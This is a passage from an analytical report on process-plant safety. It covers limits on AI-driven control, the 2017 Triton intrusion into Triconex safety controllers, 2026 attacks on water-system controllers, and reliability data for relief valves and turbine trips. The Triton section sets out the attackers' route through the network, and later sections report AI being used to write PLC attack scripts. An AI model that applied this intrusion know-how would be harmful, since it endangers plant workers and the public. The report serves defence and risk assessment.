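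The guidance favors less direct control by AI than many current deployments allow. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before an operator notices them. Benitez, by contrast, presents full automation as the main attraction of Equinix's system, since technicians no longer have time to watch dashboards. A person could approve a change every five minutes, but Google's operators had already found that kind of work too laborious. Intervention points are more practical, and the guidance suggests them for AI that updates control logic. The controller would run unattended within a normal range and need a person's approval to leave it.

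The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving an outside AI system lasting access to the control network. A system that only gives advice can work this way. A cloud controller has to send commands back in, as Google's did, so its owner can't fully follow the agencies' guidance. Running the policy inside the plant, as the new CENTUM function does, avoids the outside connection.

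The guidance is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards plants require. NSA (2025), summarising the guidance, tells owners to adopt AI only where its benefits clearly outweigh its risks.

### Limits that share the plant's computers and sensors

Critics object that software limits often depend on the same computers, sensors and networks as the controller they restrict. If a clamp runs in the same field controller as the learned policy, one intrusion could change both. A transmitter stuck at 80 bar gives the policy, the filter and the monitor the same wrong reading. CISA and its partners also warn that attackers can manipulate AI models and software to bypass safety measures.

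Designers can separate some of these parts. Google checked each command locally, so an attacker who controlled only the cloud software could choose only among actions that the data centre allowed. Equinix uses a gateway that blocks recommendations outside the safe range before they reach the local equipment. Either approach is better than putting the limits inside the learned controller's own program, but an attacker who reaches the local system or the gateway can still remove them. Even with the limits intact, an attacker could look for a harmful sequence of permitted actions, so the policy needs a worst-case analysis.

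Supporters reply that the limits are meant to act earlier and more gently than a trip. In the vessel, the clamp acts at 85 bar and reduces efficiency slightly, whereas the trip at 100 bar stops the compressor. Fewer demands on the SIS also mean fewer accidents. If the pressure reaches 100 bar once a year and the SIS has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, the SIS will fail to stop a dangerous rise about once every 100 years. Software limits that cut those demands to one every five years would reduce that to about once every 500 years, provided the fault that defeats the limits doesn't also affect the SIS.

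This is a good reason to add software limits, but not to remove any other protection. The IEC caps the risk reduction from an ordinary control system at less than ten, and that cap includes any limits that run inside the system. If the learned controller saves money by running the plant closer to its limits, it may also make demands on the protection more frequent. An owner should therefore count alarms and trips before and after installing the controller, and reconsider how far the SIS can be relied on if they increase. A hardwired limit would still work after an attacker had changed the software, but the owner would lose some of the savings.

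## Can attackers defeat a programmable safety layer?

In 2017, attackers remotely reprogrammed safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant with malware that investigators called Triton. No physical harm followed. The controllers shut the plant down twice, and the second shutdown led investigators to the malware. Both critics and defenders of programmable protection can cite the incident, since the attackers got into the controllers but the controllers shut the plant down.

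### The route to the safety controllers

E&E News reported in 2019 that the plant was Petro Rabigh, a large refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea. A later US indictment did not name the site, but the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, according to Hart Energy. The plant's safety instrumented system (SIS) used Triconex controllers from the French company Schneider Electric.

Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* summarises what US prosecutors allege. The attackers entered the company's office network in May 2017. They moved to a historian, a server that stores plant measurements and logs, and read its records on the safety controllers. From there, they used stolen passwords to get into an engineering workstation that belonged to the distributed control system (DCS) and was also connected to the SIS.

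A firewall between the office and plant networks should have stopped the attackers. According to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Julian Gutmanis, who led the first investigation, said the plant's design was secure on paper but somebody had configured the firewall badly. In the same article, Rob Lee, head of the industrial security firm Dragos, said the attackers had been inside since 2014, three years before the indictment's account begins.

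The last barrier was a physical key on each controller. With the key in the "run" position, the controller should block changes to its program. Engineers turn the key to "program" to load new logic and are supposed to turn it back afterwards. Some of Petro Rabigh's controllers still had the key in "program" while the plant was running, and E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only those.

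### Two shutdowns

In June 2017, the attackers installed an early version of Triton on a controller that protected sulphur recovery and burner equipment. The refinery shut down within minutes. The company suspected a faulty controller, but Schneider's laboratory found nothing wrong with it.

Gutmanis called that investigation insufficient. Schneider replied that its customer had not suspected an attack, and that disconnecting the processors from power had erased memory that might have held evidence of one. They also disagree about whether Schneider's staff examined the equipment at the plant. The plant restarted with the attackers still on its network.

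The attackers returned with an updated version and had it on several controllers within hours. E&E News and the podcast Darknet Diaries report that the safety system shut down part of the complex again at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, though Dark Reading gives the date as 7 August. The control room staff saw nothing wrong with the process. This time investigators found odd network traffic and then the malware, which had infected at least six controllers.

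The controllers' redundancy seems to have caused the shutdown. Each Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and compare results. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that the controller removes a processor from service if its outputs differ from those of the other two. At Petro Rabigh, a validation check between the processors failed, according to the security blog samvartaka, and the controllers went to their safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware.

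This check exists to find broken hardware, and it caught the attackers because their code was faulty. If they had put identical, working code on all three processors, the processors would probably have agreed and kept running.

The plant stayed down for more than a week. Meanwhile, the attackers deleted their tools from the workstations and tried to keep their access. When the company began sending login codes by text message, the attackers changed the phone numbers on file to capture the codes. Weeks later, they broke into a file server to learn how the refinery had responded to the shutdown.

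### Attribution, sanctions and charges

The security firm FireEye, which Petro Rabigh had hired, made the attack public on 14 December 2017 without naming the victim. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes FireEye's description of how the attackers reprogrammed SIS controllers from an engineering workstation. In October 2018, FireEye linked the operation to a state research institute in Moscow, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics. FireEye had evidence that the institute was involved in the intrusion but no proof of who wrote the malware.

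The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in October 2020, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. In March 2022, prosecutors unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says that he and others designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, and that they tried and failed to hack a US company that owned similar refineries. No court has tested these allegations.

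CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for the European Union's institutions, relayed a FireEye report that the same group had broken into a second facility and spent almost a year in its network before reaching the SIS engineering workstation.

### What the case proves

Triton showed that an attacker with no physical access can change the software in a certified safety controller while the plant is running. It is therefore reasonable, for a plant like this one, to give the SIS no credit against a capable attacker, as the analysis of the earlier example vessel did.

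The Triton attack does not prove that the attackers could have caused an explosion. To do that, they would have had to create a dangerous condition and keep the SIS from responding to it. Samvartaka describes Triton as a backdoor through which the attackers could later load destructive code. Investigators apparently recovered no such code, and the attackers may not have written it yet. Unnamed sources told E&E News that the shutdowns were probably accidental and that the attackers had wanted to stay hidden until the right moment.

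The two shutdowns are too little data to show that safety controllers fail safe under attack. Both known attempts ended in a shutdown, but even if the attempts were independent, that result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of shutdown as low as 22% per attempt. The sample is also biased, because investigators found Triton only after it stopped the plant. They would have had no reason to look for an implant that ran smoothly.

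The shutdowns were also costly. Dragos considered a forced shutdown the easiest way to do damage through an SIS, because almost any unexplained change makes operators distrust the system and stop the plant. An owner worried mainly about lost production could reasonably count Triton as a successful attack.

### The hazards a spring valve would have covered

Gutmanis described the worst case at Petro Rabigh as a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide, or an explosion from high pressure and temperature. Without the plant's own hazard studies, outsiders can't say which of these the SIS alone was preventing. But the physics of the equipment it protected gives a rough division:

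| Hazard | Would a relief valve help? | Protection without software |
|---|---|---|
| Excess pressure in a vessel | Yes, if it is big enough and can discharge safely | The relief valve itself, or a stronger vessel |
| Overheating | Only if pressure rises before the metal fails | A temperature sensor wired through an analog relay to a shut-off valve |
| Burner goes out and unburnt fuel collects | No | A flame detector wired through a relay to the fuel valve |
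| Toxic gas leaks at normal pressure | No | A gas detector wired to isolation valves, which limits the leak |

Burner faults show the limits of a spring-loaded relief valve. If the flame goes out while fuel keeps flowing, the furnace fills with an explosive mixture at close to atmospheric pressure. The pressure is too low to open the valve until the mixture ignites, which is too late to prevent an explosion. A burner management system prevents this by cutting off the fuel when the flame goes out, and it was one of the systems that the infected controllers ran.

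A relief valve can also replace one hazard with another. On a vessel of gas rich in hydrogen sulphide, the valve usually vents to a flare that burns the gas. If an attacker can also put out the flare, the valve will keep the vessel from bursting but release toxic gas into the air.

Relief valves would still have made an attack harder. Dragos points out that an attacker who wants physical damage has to find a place where disabling the SIS leads to disaster and there is no physical safeguard to prevent it. Every adequate relief valve removes one such place. Relief valves would not remove the hazards from the burners and the toxic gas, which require either a hardwired circuit or an SIS that can resist attack.

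### Keys, separate networks and newer hardware

Engineers who favour programmable protection can reply with good reason that the plant hit by Triton had neglected several precautions, any of which might have stopped the attack. Dragos said that a controller in run mode would have blocked arbitrary changes to its logic. It also described safety networks that let data out through a read-only firewall and keep the controllers and their workstation on the protected side. An attacker who took over the rest of the plant would then also need to find a flaw in the firewall.

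Newer equipment is also more secure. According to Dragos, later Triconex models dropped the built-in maintenance accounts that an intruder could misuse, and they require the workstation and the controller to prove their identities to each other with digital certificates. Schneider's investigation found that Triton had used a previously unknown weakness in the controller, although Dragos had earlier reported that the malware exploited none. Schneider fixed the weakness in a version released in June 2018, the FBI says, but older versions were still in use almost four years later.

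These precautions have drawbacks. On a fully separate network, the DCS can't use the SIS's sensor readings, which are often valuable for ordinary control. Engineers also have to walk to the safety workstation to change anything. Dragos considered this acceptable because safety logic changes much less often than control logic, and that judgment seems right for most plants.

The key is a physical object, so no message can turn it. A good key switch gives a programmable controller some of the benefit of a non-programmable device, because the controller's logic can be complicated and still cannot be changed while the plant runs. But this works only if the key's position physically blocks writing to memory. According to samvartaka, the Triton implant would have let attackers keep changing the controller's memory whatever position the key was later turned to. That suggests software inside the controller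 enforced the key's position, so malware in the same controller could ignore it.

Plant staff who find a key in the wrong position therefore have to consider what someone might have loaded while it was there, as well as turning it back. An ordinary proof test might not reveal an implant, because one that is waiting for instructions could let the trip work normally during the test.

### The shared workstation

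Any SIS that engineers can reprogram needs a computer that is allowed to reprogram it. At Petro Rabigh that computer was also connected to the DCS, so the attackers used the same route as the engineers and didn't have to break into the safety system separately.

Dragos reports that many sites put the SIS and the DCS on the same network to save money on wiring and support. Engineers then connect to that network from their office computers through an intermediate server. Anyone who steals an engineer's password or infects that office computer can follow the same path to the safety controllers.

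Digital certificates don't solve this. They let the controller confirm that it is communicating with the authorised workstation, but the attackers had taken over that workstation. Passwords have the same weakness if one account works on both the control and safety systems.

A properly used key would limit the attacker to the hours when engineers are making changes. If engineers turn it to "program" four times a year for eight hours each time, the controller is writable for 32 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.4% of the time. An intruder who gets in for one random hour will almost certainly find it locked, but one who stays for a year, as the group did at the second facility, will be present all four times it is writable.

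The FBI recommends connecting engineering workstations only to the safety network, keeping controllers in locked cabinets, and scanning any disk or USB drive before use. Operators should get an alarm whenever a controller's key is in the "program" position. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) also recommends one-way data links and strict management of privileged accounts.

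A plant that did all of this would be a far harder target than Petro Rabigh. An infected file could still arrive on a USB drive, but the attacker could no longer watch the result or send further commands. The malware would have to work the first time, and the Triton attackers failed twice even with a live connection. However, the protection depends on staff keeping up dozens of habits for decades. A relief valve also needs maintenance, but neglecting it doesn't let an attacker disable it remotely.

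### How much an attacker needs to know

Besides reprogramming the SIS, an attacker has to know which valve to close, how fast the pressure or temperature will then rise, and what other safeguards might act. Dragos judged in 2017 that an attacker probably couldn't learn all this by spying on networks alone. Samvartaka similarly argued that even plants that do the same job differ in scale, equipment and settings, so the attacker must study each one separately.

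This is a good reason to think Triton would not spread from plant to plant like an ordinary virus, but it is less reassuring for the owner of one important plant. The attackers at Petro Rabigh had time, and they had access to the historian, with its long record of how the process responds to changes. The worst-case attacker assumed in consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) is a pessimistic model of a typical criminal but a fairly realistic one of a state agency with several years to prepare.

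Dragos and samvartaka were also estimating the effort for human specialists. AI models can now read unfamiliar code, manuals and drawings much faster than people, which probably reduces the effort needed for some of this study. But they can't read details that nobody wrote down, such as a valve that sticks or an alarm that operators have learned to ignore. Plants will vary in how much their safety depends on such details, and it would be unwise to rely on them.

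### Attacks and tests in 2026

Attackers targeted more than 100 American water and wastewater systems in July 2026, according to the first official count of the campaign. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reports that the attackers changed passwords and network addresses on programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Some utilities had to run equipment by hand or tell customers to boil their water. Many of the controllers were easy to find because utilities had connected them directly to cellular modems, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026).

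Attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone, McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. CBS News reported in *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) that officials suspected hackers backed by Iran. CISA had not attributed the attacks by late August, but Musheno (2026) had already called them Iranian and months in the making in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS.

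These attackers reached ordinary controllers, locked operators out and disconnected equipment. None of the reported effects required them to defeat a safety layer. *Why Hackers Keep Going After U.S. Water Supplies* (Iyegar, 2026) found no sign of major disruption or lasting damage as of mid-August. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about whether an SIS can withstand attack, but better evidence about how owners behave. Utilities that leave a PLC open to the internet are unlikely to audit the keys on a safety controller, so a device that needs no cybersecurity would suit them. Iyegar also mentions a 2024 attack that made a tank in Texas overflow, the kind of accident that a hardwired float switch prevents.

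On 19 August 2026, US agencies warned of a campaign against Siemens S7 controllers, which are used in energy, water, manufacturing and food production. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that unidentified attackers were searching for controllers exposed to the internet and using AI to write attack scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies called this an active threat. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) adds that the attackers used AI both to get in and to carry out later steps of the attack.

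Greig describes reconnaissance and preparation, which are several steps short of reprogramming a safety layer. The choice of target still matters to owners of safety systems, because Siemens sells fail-safe versions of its S7 controllers that can run safety functions and ordinary control on the same processor. At a plant that uses one this way, an attacker who reaches the control system has also reached the device meant to limit the damage.

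*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that Anthropic's Claude could help hackers plan attacks on PLCs of the kind water utilities use. Planning such an attack is much easier than silently disabling a locked safety controller on its own network, but the result still weakens any defence that relies on attackers lacking skill. In 2017, someone had to work out an undocumented Triconex communication method before Triton could exist, and samvartaka noted that publication of the malware had already spared later attackers that work.

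### Tests and records that would settle the question

The takeover test proposed earlier for a digital overspeed trip needs some additions for a full SIS. The team should start with control of the engineering workstation and valid passwords, as the Triton attackers did. The controllers should be current models with their keys in "run". The exercise should last through at least one real maintenance job, so that the team can attempt the takeover when an engineer turns a key out of "run".

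At the end, a technician would apply a dangerous pressure at the sensor and check whether the shut-off valve closes. The team should be free to choose when its implant becomes active, because a test that catches only permanently active malware would miss malware like Triton. The organisers would need to repeat the exercise on several manufacturers' products and publish the results but not the methods.

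If skilled teams repeatedly failed to defeat a well-run safety instrumented system (SIS), owners could reasonably rely on it for protection against hazards that no spring-loaded valve covers, such as burner faults. If the teams succeeded even occasionally, those hazards would need a hardwired circuit wherever the consequences were severe enough.

Either result would apply only to plants that resemble the test, so regulators would also need to know how plants are run. They could ask owners how many safety controllers share a network or workstation with the DCS, how many are old models with known flaws, and how many hours a year each controller's key is left in the "program" position. The controller could record those hours automatically.

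Unexplained shutdowns also need better records. In June 2017, the best evidence of the attack on Petro Rabigh was in the controller's memory, and it disappeared when the processors lost power. If owners copied that memory before disconnecting anything and had someone outside the plant examine it, they might learn whether such attacks are rare or whether others have gone unnoticed because their malware didn't have the same bugs.

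## Do mechanical devices work when they are needed?

Triton could not have reached a spring-loaded relief valve, but a valve that has rusted shut protects a vessel no better than a hacked safety controller. Mechanical devices can sit idle for years before a plant needs them, so their value depends on how often they develop hidden faults and how soon someone finds those faults.

### How the devices fail

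A relief valve that leaks or opens early wastes product but usually harms nobody. It is more dangerous when a valve stays shut while the pressure rises. This can happen because corrosion locks its moving parts, deposits clog its inlet, or a technician fits the wrong spring or overtightens the right one.

The valve's steel surfaces can also bond to each other. *Investigation of Adhesion Formation* (Bukowski, Gross and Goble, 2013) studied tests of new valves with stainless-steel seats and discs. In about 46% of the valves, the disc had stuck to the seat to some degree before installation. Most of these bonds break easily, but in one vulnerable group of small, low-pressure valves, about 0.8% stuck firmly enough to be useless.

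Repeated pressure changes weaken a rupture disc, so it tends to burst early, which stops production and can release gas unnecessarily. It can also burst too late, for example if pressure has built up behind it or someone has installed it backwards.

Dirt, rust or old oil can hold a turbine's overspeed bolt in place. Even if the bolt moves, the steam valves have to close, and salts or oxides can jam them. *Operating Experience Feedback Report* (Ornstein, 1995), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a survey of 21 major turbine failures between 1950 and 1972. In five of them, the turbine sped up and threw fragments through its casing because steam valves had stuck.

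One fault can jam several valves at once. At Uskmouth in Britain in 1956, a turbine reached 170% of its normal speed and burst. By one account, water had leaked into the oil and formed a rusty sludge that jammed both the control valves and the backup trip valves. The survey instead attributes the failure to deposits on the steam valves, and neither account involves software.

### From hidden faults to accidents

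The earlier rule of thumb for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) has a simple derivation. If hidden faults develop at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance that a device has failed by $t$ years after its last test is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when that number is small. A demand can come at any time between tests, so the PFD is the average over the test interval $T$:

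$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If the failure rate $\lambda$ is 0.01 a year, testing every two years gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, and testing every five years gives 0.025. The frequency of harm is the PFD multiplied by the demand rate.

According to Vysus Group's *Relief valve inspection optimisation*, a relief valve typically faces a demand once every 10 to 50 years. With one demand every ten years, the valve tested every two years fails to protect its vessel about once in 1,000 years, and the one tested every five years about once in 400. If demands are more frequent, for instance under a learned controller, harm becomes proportionally more frequent.

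The formula for the PFD assumes that every device works on the day it goes into service. Bukowski, Goble and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg*, add a term for devices that don't. If $P_0$ is the chance that a valve is stuck when installed or sticks very soon afterwards, then

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx P_0 + \frac{(1-P_0)\,\lambda T}{2}$$

With $P_0$ at 0.01, the valve tested every two years has a PFD of about 0.02 instead of 0.01. Testing it more often can't bring the PFD below 0.01, because each reinstallation carries the same risk.

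The formula also assumes that old valves fail no faster than new ones. The American Petroleum Institute's inspection standard, API 581, allows for ageing by using a Weibull curve, in which the chance of failure by time $t$ is

$$1 - e^{-(t/\eta)^\beta}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if $\beta$ is 1 and rises with age if $\beta$ is greater than 1. Vysus Group argues that a constant rate is a fair simplification for valves in moderate and severe service, because the standard describes their failures as mostly random.

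### What bench tests have found

Some of the best data come from the Savannah River Site, a US government nuclear complex in South Carolina that tests all its relief valves in one workshop. A technician puts each valve on a stand and raises the pressure until it opens. *Statistical Performance Evaluation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Reliability Improvements* (Watson, Gross and Harris, 2015) counts a valve as failed if it needs at least 1.3 times its set pressure to open, and as stuck shut if it needs at least 1.5 times. For the 110-bar valve on the example vessel, those thresholds would be 143 and 165 bar.

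Of 1,447 used valves that the site tested between 2003 and 2014, 29 failed, including 15 that were stuck shut. About 1% of the valves were thus stuck shut when tested, an average of 3.9 years after installation. If they stuck at a steady rate over those years, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) was about 0.005. If they were stuck from the start, it was about 0.01. The relief valve PFD of 0.01 used for the example vessel is therefore reasonable, at least for a site that maintains its valves this carefully.

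Bukowski, Goble and colleagues studied a group of valves from the same workshop that performed much worse. These were small, low-pressure valves with stainless-steel seats and at least one carbon-steel part. In 195 tests, 13 were stuck shut. The two studies cover mostly the same years, so these 13 probably account for most of the 15 stuck valves that Watson and colleagues counted.

Bukowski, Goble and Harris (2021), in *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data*, found far fewer failures in one model with a soft seat. They also give results for gate valves on a North Sea oil and gas platform, a type that shutdown systems use to close off a pipe. The table converts the results to yearly rates, and the PFDs assume that every failure was dangerous and that faults develop steadily:

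| Devices | Experience | Failures | Failures per valve-year | Average PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All used relief valves, Savannah River | 1,447 tests, about 5,700 valve-years | 15 | 0.003 | 0.005, tested every 4 years |
| Vulnerable steel-seated group, Savannah River | 195 tests, 738 valve-years | 13 | 0.018 | 0.035, tested every 4 years |
| One soft-seated model, Savannah River | 271 valves, 1,057 valve-years | 1 | 0.001 | 0.002, tested every 4 years |
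| Gate valves, North Sea | 60 valves, 120 valve-years | 0 | Below 0.025 (95% confidence) | Below 0.006, tested every 6 months |

The choice of relief valve changes the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by a factor of nearly 20, which is more than most owners could gain by testing more often. But the figure for the soft-seated model is uncertain because it is based on a single failure. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be about five times as high.

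Maintenance also makes a large difference. Bukowski, Goble and colleagues traced the 13 failures in the vulnerable group to their causes and held the site responsible for seven. Four of those valves had stayed in service 11 to 15 months past their test dates, two were unsuitable for the job, and one had stood outdoors unprotected from the weather. Counting only the other six failures lowers the failure rate from 0.018 to 0.008 a year. An owner who uses a rate that assumes perfect maintenance may believe a valve is about twice as reliable as it is.

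Cheap fixes can help valves open at the right pressure. Savannah River encouraged staff to put soft plastic caps on discharge pipes to keep out rain, insects and birds' nests, and to replace carbon-steel washers with stainless ones. Watson and colleagues found that the share of valves opening at 1.1 times their set pressure or more fell from 9.5% before 2011 to 5.2% afterwards. The share needing 1.3 times their set pressure also fell, but there were too few such valves to rule out chance.

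Other companies' records suggest that many stuck valves never worked. exida's *Results of Statistical Analysis of Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* covers three large companies and estimates that 1% to 1.6% of valves were unable to open from the day they were installed. Faults that developed later were rare, and would add only about 0.002 to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) even with five years between tests. A test just before installation could therefore be more useful than frequent tests afterwards. Savannah River already requires a test within the six months before a valve goes into service.

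Another decade of work supported this finding. According to *Analysis of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (2018), researchers had found physical explanations for valves that were stuck from the start. The data still did not justify going more than four or five years between tests, because too little was known about older valves.

There do not seem to be comparable public data on rupture discs.

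### What the tests miss

A bench test can remove the fault it is meant to detect. Bukowski, Goble and colleagues describe two valves that first opened at 1.5 times their set pressure. When technicians tested each valve three more times, it opened within 2 pounds per square inch of its set pressure, because the first opening had broken the bond holding it shut. A workshop that recorded only the later results would have called both valves healthy. Cleaning a valve before its first test, or knocking it on the way to the workshop, could hide the same fault.

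The bench test also doesn't check the pipework. A valve can pass and then be reinstalled on a blocked inlet, or behind a hand valve that someone forgot to reopen. It can also pass with the wrong parts inside. One Savannah River valve passed its test when new in 2001 but needed 2.4 times its set pressure to open in 2004 and 3.2 times in 2007. When staff took it apart, they found that the manufacturer had fitted the wrong spring.

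Nobody can test a rupture disc without destroying it, so manufacturers burst sample discs from the same batch. If they burst 30 samples and find no faults, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of the batch are bad. These tests also cannot detect fatigue or corrosion that develops after installation, so owners replace discs on a schedule or inspect them for visible damage.

Tests of turbine protection can be dangerous as well as incomplete, as accidents at Salem and Duvha showed.

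### Salem, 1991

On 9 November 1991, an operator at the Salem Unit 2 nuclear plant in New Jersey was running a monthly test of the turbine's mechanical protection while the plant was at full power. The test required the operator to hold a lever that disabled the overspeed bolt and 12 other trip signals. Three electrically operated solenoid valves remained as protection. Opening them was supposed to release the oil pressure that held the steam valves open.

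According to Ornstein, the oil pressure in the trip system dropped for a second and a half just after the operator finished the checks. The reactor shut down and the steam valves began to close, but the first solenoid valve jammed, so the steam valves reopened when the pressure recovered. Half a minute later the generator disconnected from the grid, as designed, and the unloaded turbine began to speed up. The other two solenoid valves should have acted at 103% of normal speed, but they had jammed too. The operator was still holding the lever, so the bolt could not act either.

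The turbine reached about 2,900 rpm, compared with a normal speed of 1,800. Blades tore through the steel casing, hydrogen from the generator exploded, and oil caught fire. Repairs took six months and cost between $100 million and $600 million.

Earlier tests should have revealed the jammed valves. The staff tested two of the solenoid valves as a pair, and the turbine would pass if either one worked. Three weeks before the accident both failed, but the staff did not believe that two valves could jam at once. They concluded that the test procedure was wrong and restarted the turbine. The NRC's *Recent Solenoid-Operated Valve Experiences Involving Maintenance and Testing Deficiencies* recounts that in February 1991 the agency had already published details of about four dozen solenoid valve problems at American reactors.

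EPRI cites the Salem accident as a failure of a mechanical overspeed trip. This is misleading, because the operator had disabled the trip's bolt and the parts that jammed were solenoid valves, which electronic trips also use. But the accident does show that hardware without software can fail, since the jammed valves ran no program. Dirt or corrosion can disable several such valves as thoroughly as an attacker could.

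Before the accident, the turbine's manufacturer had estimated that it would throw fragments between once in a million and once in ten million years of operation. Based on Salem alone, Ornstein estimated the rate of destructive overspeed at American nuclear plants at about once in 1,000 turbine-years. One accident allows only a rough estimate, but even the low end of its 95% confidence range, about once in 40,000 turbine-years, is 25 times the manufacturer's highest estimate. The manufacturer had assumed better testing and maintenance than the turbine received, and had left out errors that could disable several parts together.

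A different test might have prevented the accident. At the neighbouring Hope Creek plant, staff tested the bolt and the electrical overspeed trip one at a time, and the other stayed active. After the accident, Salem's owner added a backup solenoid valve that could trip the turbine during tests, and changed the system so staff could test each valve separately.

### Duvha, 2011

The overspeed bolt failed at Duvha, a coal-fired power station in South Africa. According to the Department of Public Enterprises, the law required the owner, Eskom, to test each turbine's overspeed protection once a year with the unit disconnected from the grid. Unit 4 normally ran at 3,000 rpm, and Fin24's *Eskom reports 600MW electricity shortage* (2011) says its bolt was meant to act when the turbine exceeded that speed by more than 10%.

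During the test on 9 February 2011, the bolt mechanism did not trip the turbine. The electronic governor, which normally controls the speed, also failed to limit it. The record of a parliamentary briefing published by People's Assembly says a modification had allowed the turbine to accelerate so fast that the operators had only seconds to press the emergency buttons after it passed 3,500 rpm. The turbine broke apart at about 4,100 rpm, when the forces on its blades were nearly 90% higher than normal, but nobody was hurt.

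In a statement reproduced in Politicsweb's *Eskom's profits at R12.8bn so far*, Eskom said the investigation had found that the root cause was a 2004 modification to the governor and the direct cause was an operator's departure from the test procedure. The investigating team included independent experts appointed by the insurers. Eskom's explanation covers why the turbine accelerated rapidly, but not why the bolt failed to stop it, as it should have done regardless of what the governor or the operator did.

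Duvha shows the danger of a live test, but such a test has the advantage of checking the bolt, the linkage and the steam valves together. Testing an electronic trip with a simulated signal doesn't check the speed probe or prove that the steam valves will close.

### Callide, 2021

Hardwired relays and solenoid valves need a power supply, unlike springs and spinning weights. In May 2021, the turbine-generator at Callide C4, a coal-fired unit in Queensland, Australia, broke apart after the unit lost the direct-current supply to its critical protection circuits.

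ESD News' *Callide C4 incident "could not have been anticipated"* reports that the loss of DC falsely triggered the arc flap protection, which is meant to cut the power when an electrical arc forces open a vent in the switchgear. This cut off the unit's AC as well, which stopped the turbine's oil pumps and kept the battery charger from restoring the DC. An automatic switch should have connected a standby supply, but an incident in January had damaged the switch.

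Engineers often design a circuit to trip when its current stops, as in the relay loop described earlier, to handle a loss of power. Callide shows that this rule doesn't always work, because cutting the power may be safe for switchgear but not for a turbine that still needs oil. The operator, CS Energy, has since changed the design so that a battery stays connected during switching and the arc flap protection ignores brief dips in the DC supply.

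An attacker can also disable a device through its power supply. A relay with no network port will still fail to trip if it needs power to do so and an attacker has switched off its supply through a networked battery charger.

### The price of being unreachable

Relief valves are immune to hacking and don't seem to be much less reliable as a result. A well-maintained valve has a PFD of roughly 0.005 to 0.01, similar to that of many single-channel safety systems. Redundant electronics can in theory achieve a much lower PFD, but they still depend on a shut-off valve that can stick. EPRI cites a 1997 industry report of 127 critical failures among 552 emergency shutdown valves, including 46 failures to move. These figures can't be converted to a PFD because they don't include length of service, but they show that the final valve is often the weak part.

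Overspeed bolts probably do reduce reliability somewhat. No one has published field PFDs for bolts and electronic trips on similar turbines, so the comparison below uses invented failure rates. In this example, the bolt and the electronics each develop a hidden fault once in 100 years, and the steam valves once in 50. Staff test the bolt and the steam valves yearly and the electronics every three months, the interval EPRI says one nuclear insurer requires for simulated tests. The turbine needs its trip once in ten years.

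| | Bolt | Electronic trip |
|---|---|---|
| PFD of speed detection | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| PFD of steam valves | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| PFD of both together | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Wrecked turbines a year, from failed trips | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |
| Wrecked turbines a year, from live tests | 0.0010 | 0 |

The last row assumes that operators fail to stop the turbine in one in ten tests where the bolt sticks. More frequent testing improves the electronic trip only slightly, because both systems use the same steam valves. Even perfect electronics would leave a PFD of 0.010. The bigger difference comes from the live tests, which cause 40% of the wrecks that occur with the bolt system.

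Suppose an attacker can disable the electronic trip and overspeed the turbine, but can't affect the bolt or the steam valves. With these numbers, the bolt is the safer choice if such attacks happen more often than about once in 700 years. If the owner can test the bolt without overspeeding the turbine, for instance by injecting oil behind it, the threshold drops to about once in 2,600 years. An owner who expects to be a target should hesitate to remove the bolt, while an owner whose trip is well isolated from every network has a good case for using an electronic trip instead.

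Better data could replace the invented numbers. Owners could publish the result of every bolt test, including how long each turbine spent above its normal speed and whether anything else had to stop it. For relief valves, it would be most useful to know when they stick. A group of companies could remove 1,000 valves one month after installing them and test them without cleaning them first. If 1% are stuck from the start, about ten would fail, which would justify spending more on design and pre-installation tests. If that 1% builds up evenly over four years, probably none would fail, which would justify testing valves in service more often.

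Real demands would be better evidence than either kind of test. If owners whose relief valves have opening sensors also recorded the vessel's pressure when a valve opened, they would learn how the valve performed with its own pipework and before any technician had disturbed it.

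## Harms that relief devices and interlocks cannot limit

Even a relief valve that never stuck would not prevent some serious harms. A mechanical device limits one quantity at one place, such as the pressure in a vessel or the speed of a shaft. The material it releases can still hurt people, as can a reaction too fast for it to control or a dangerous change in a quantity it doesn't measure.

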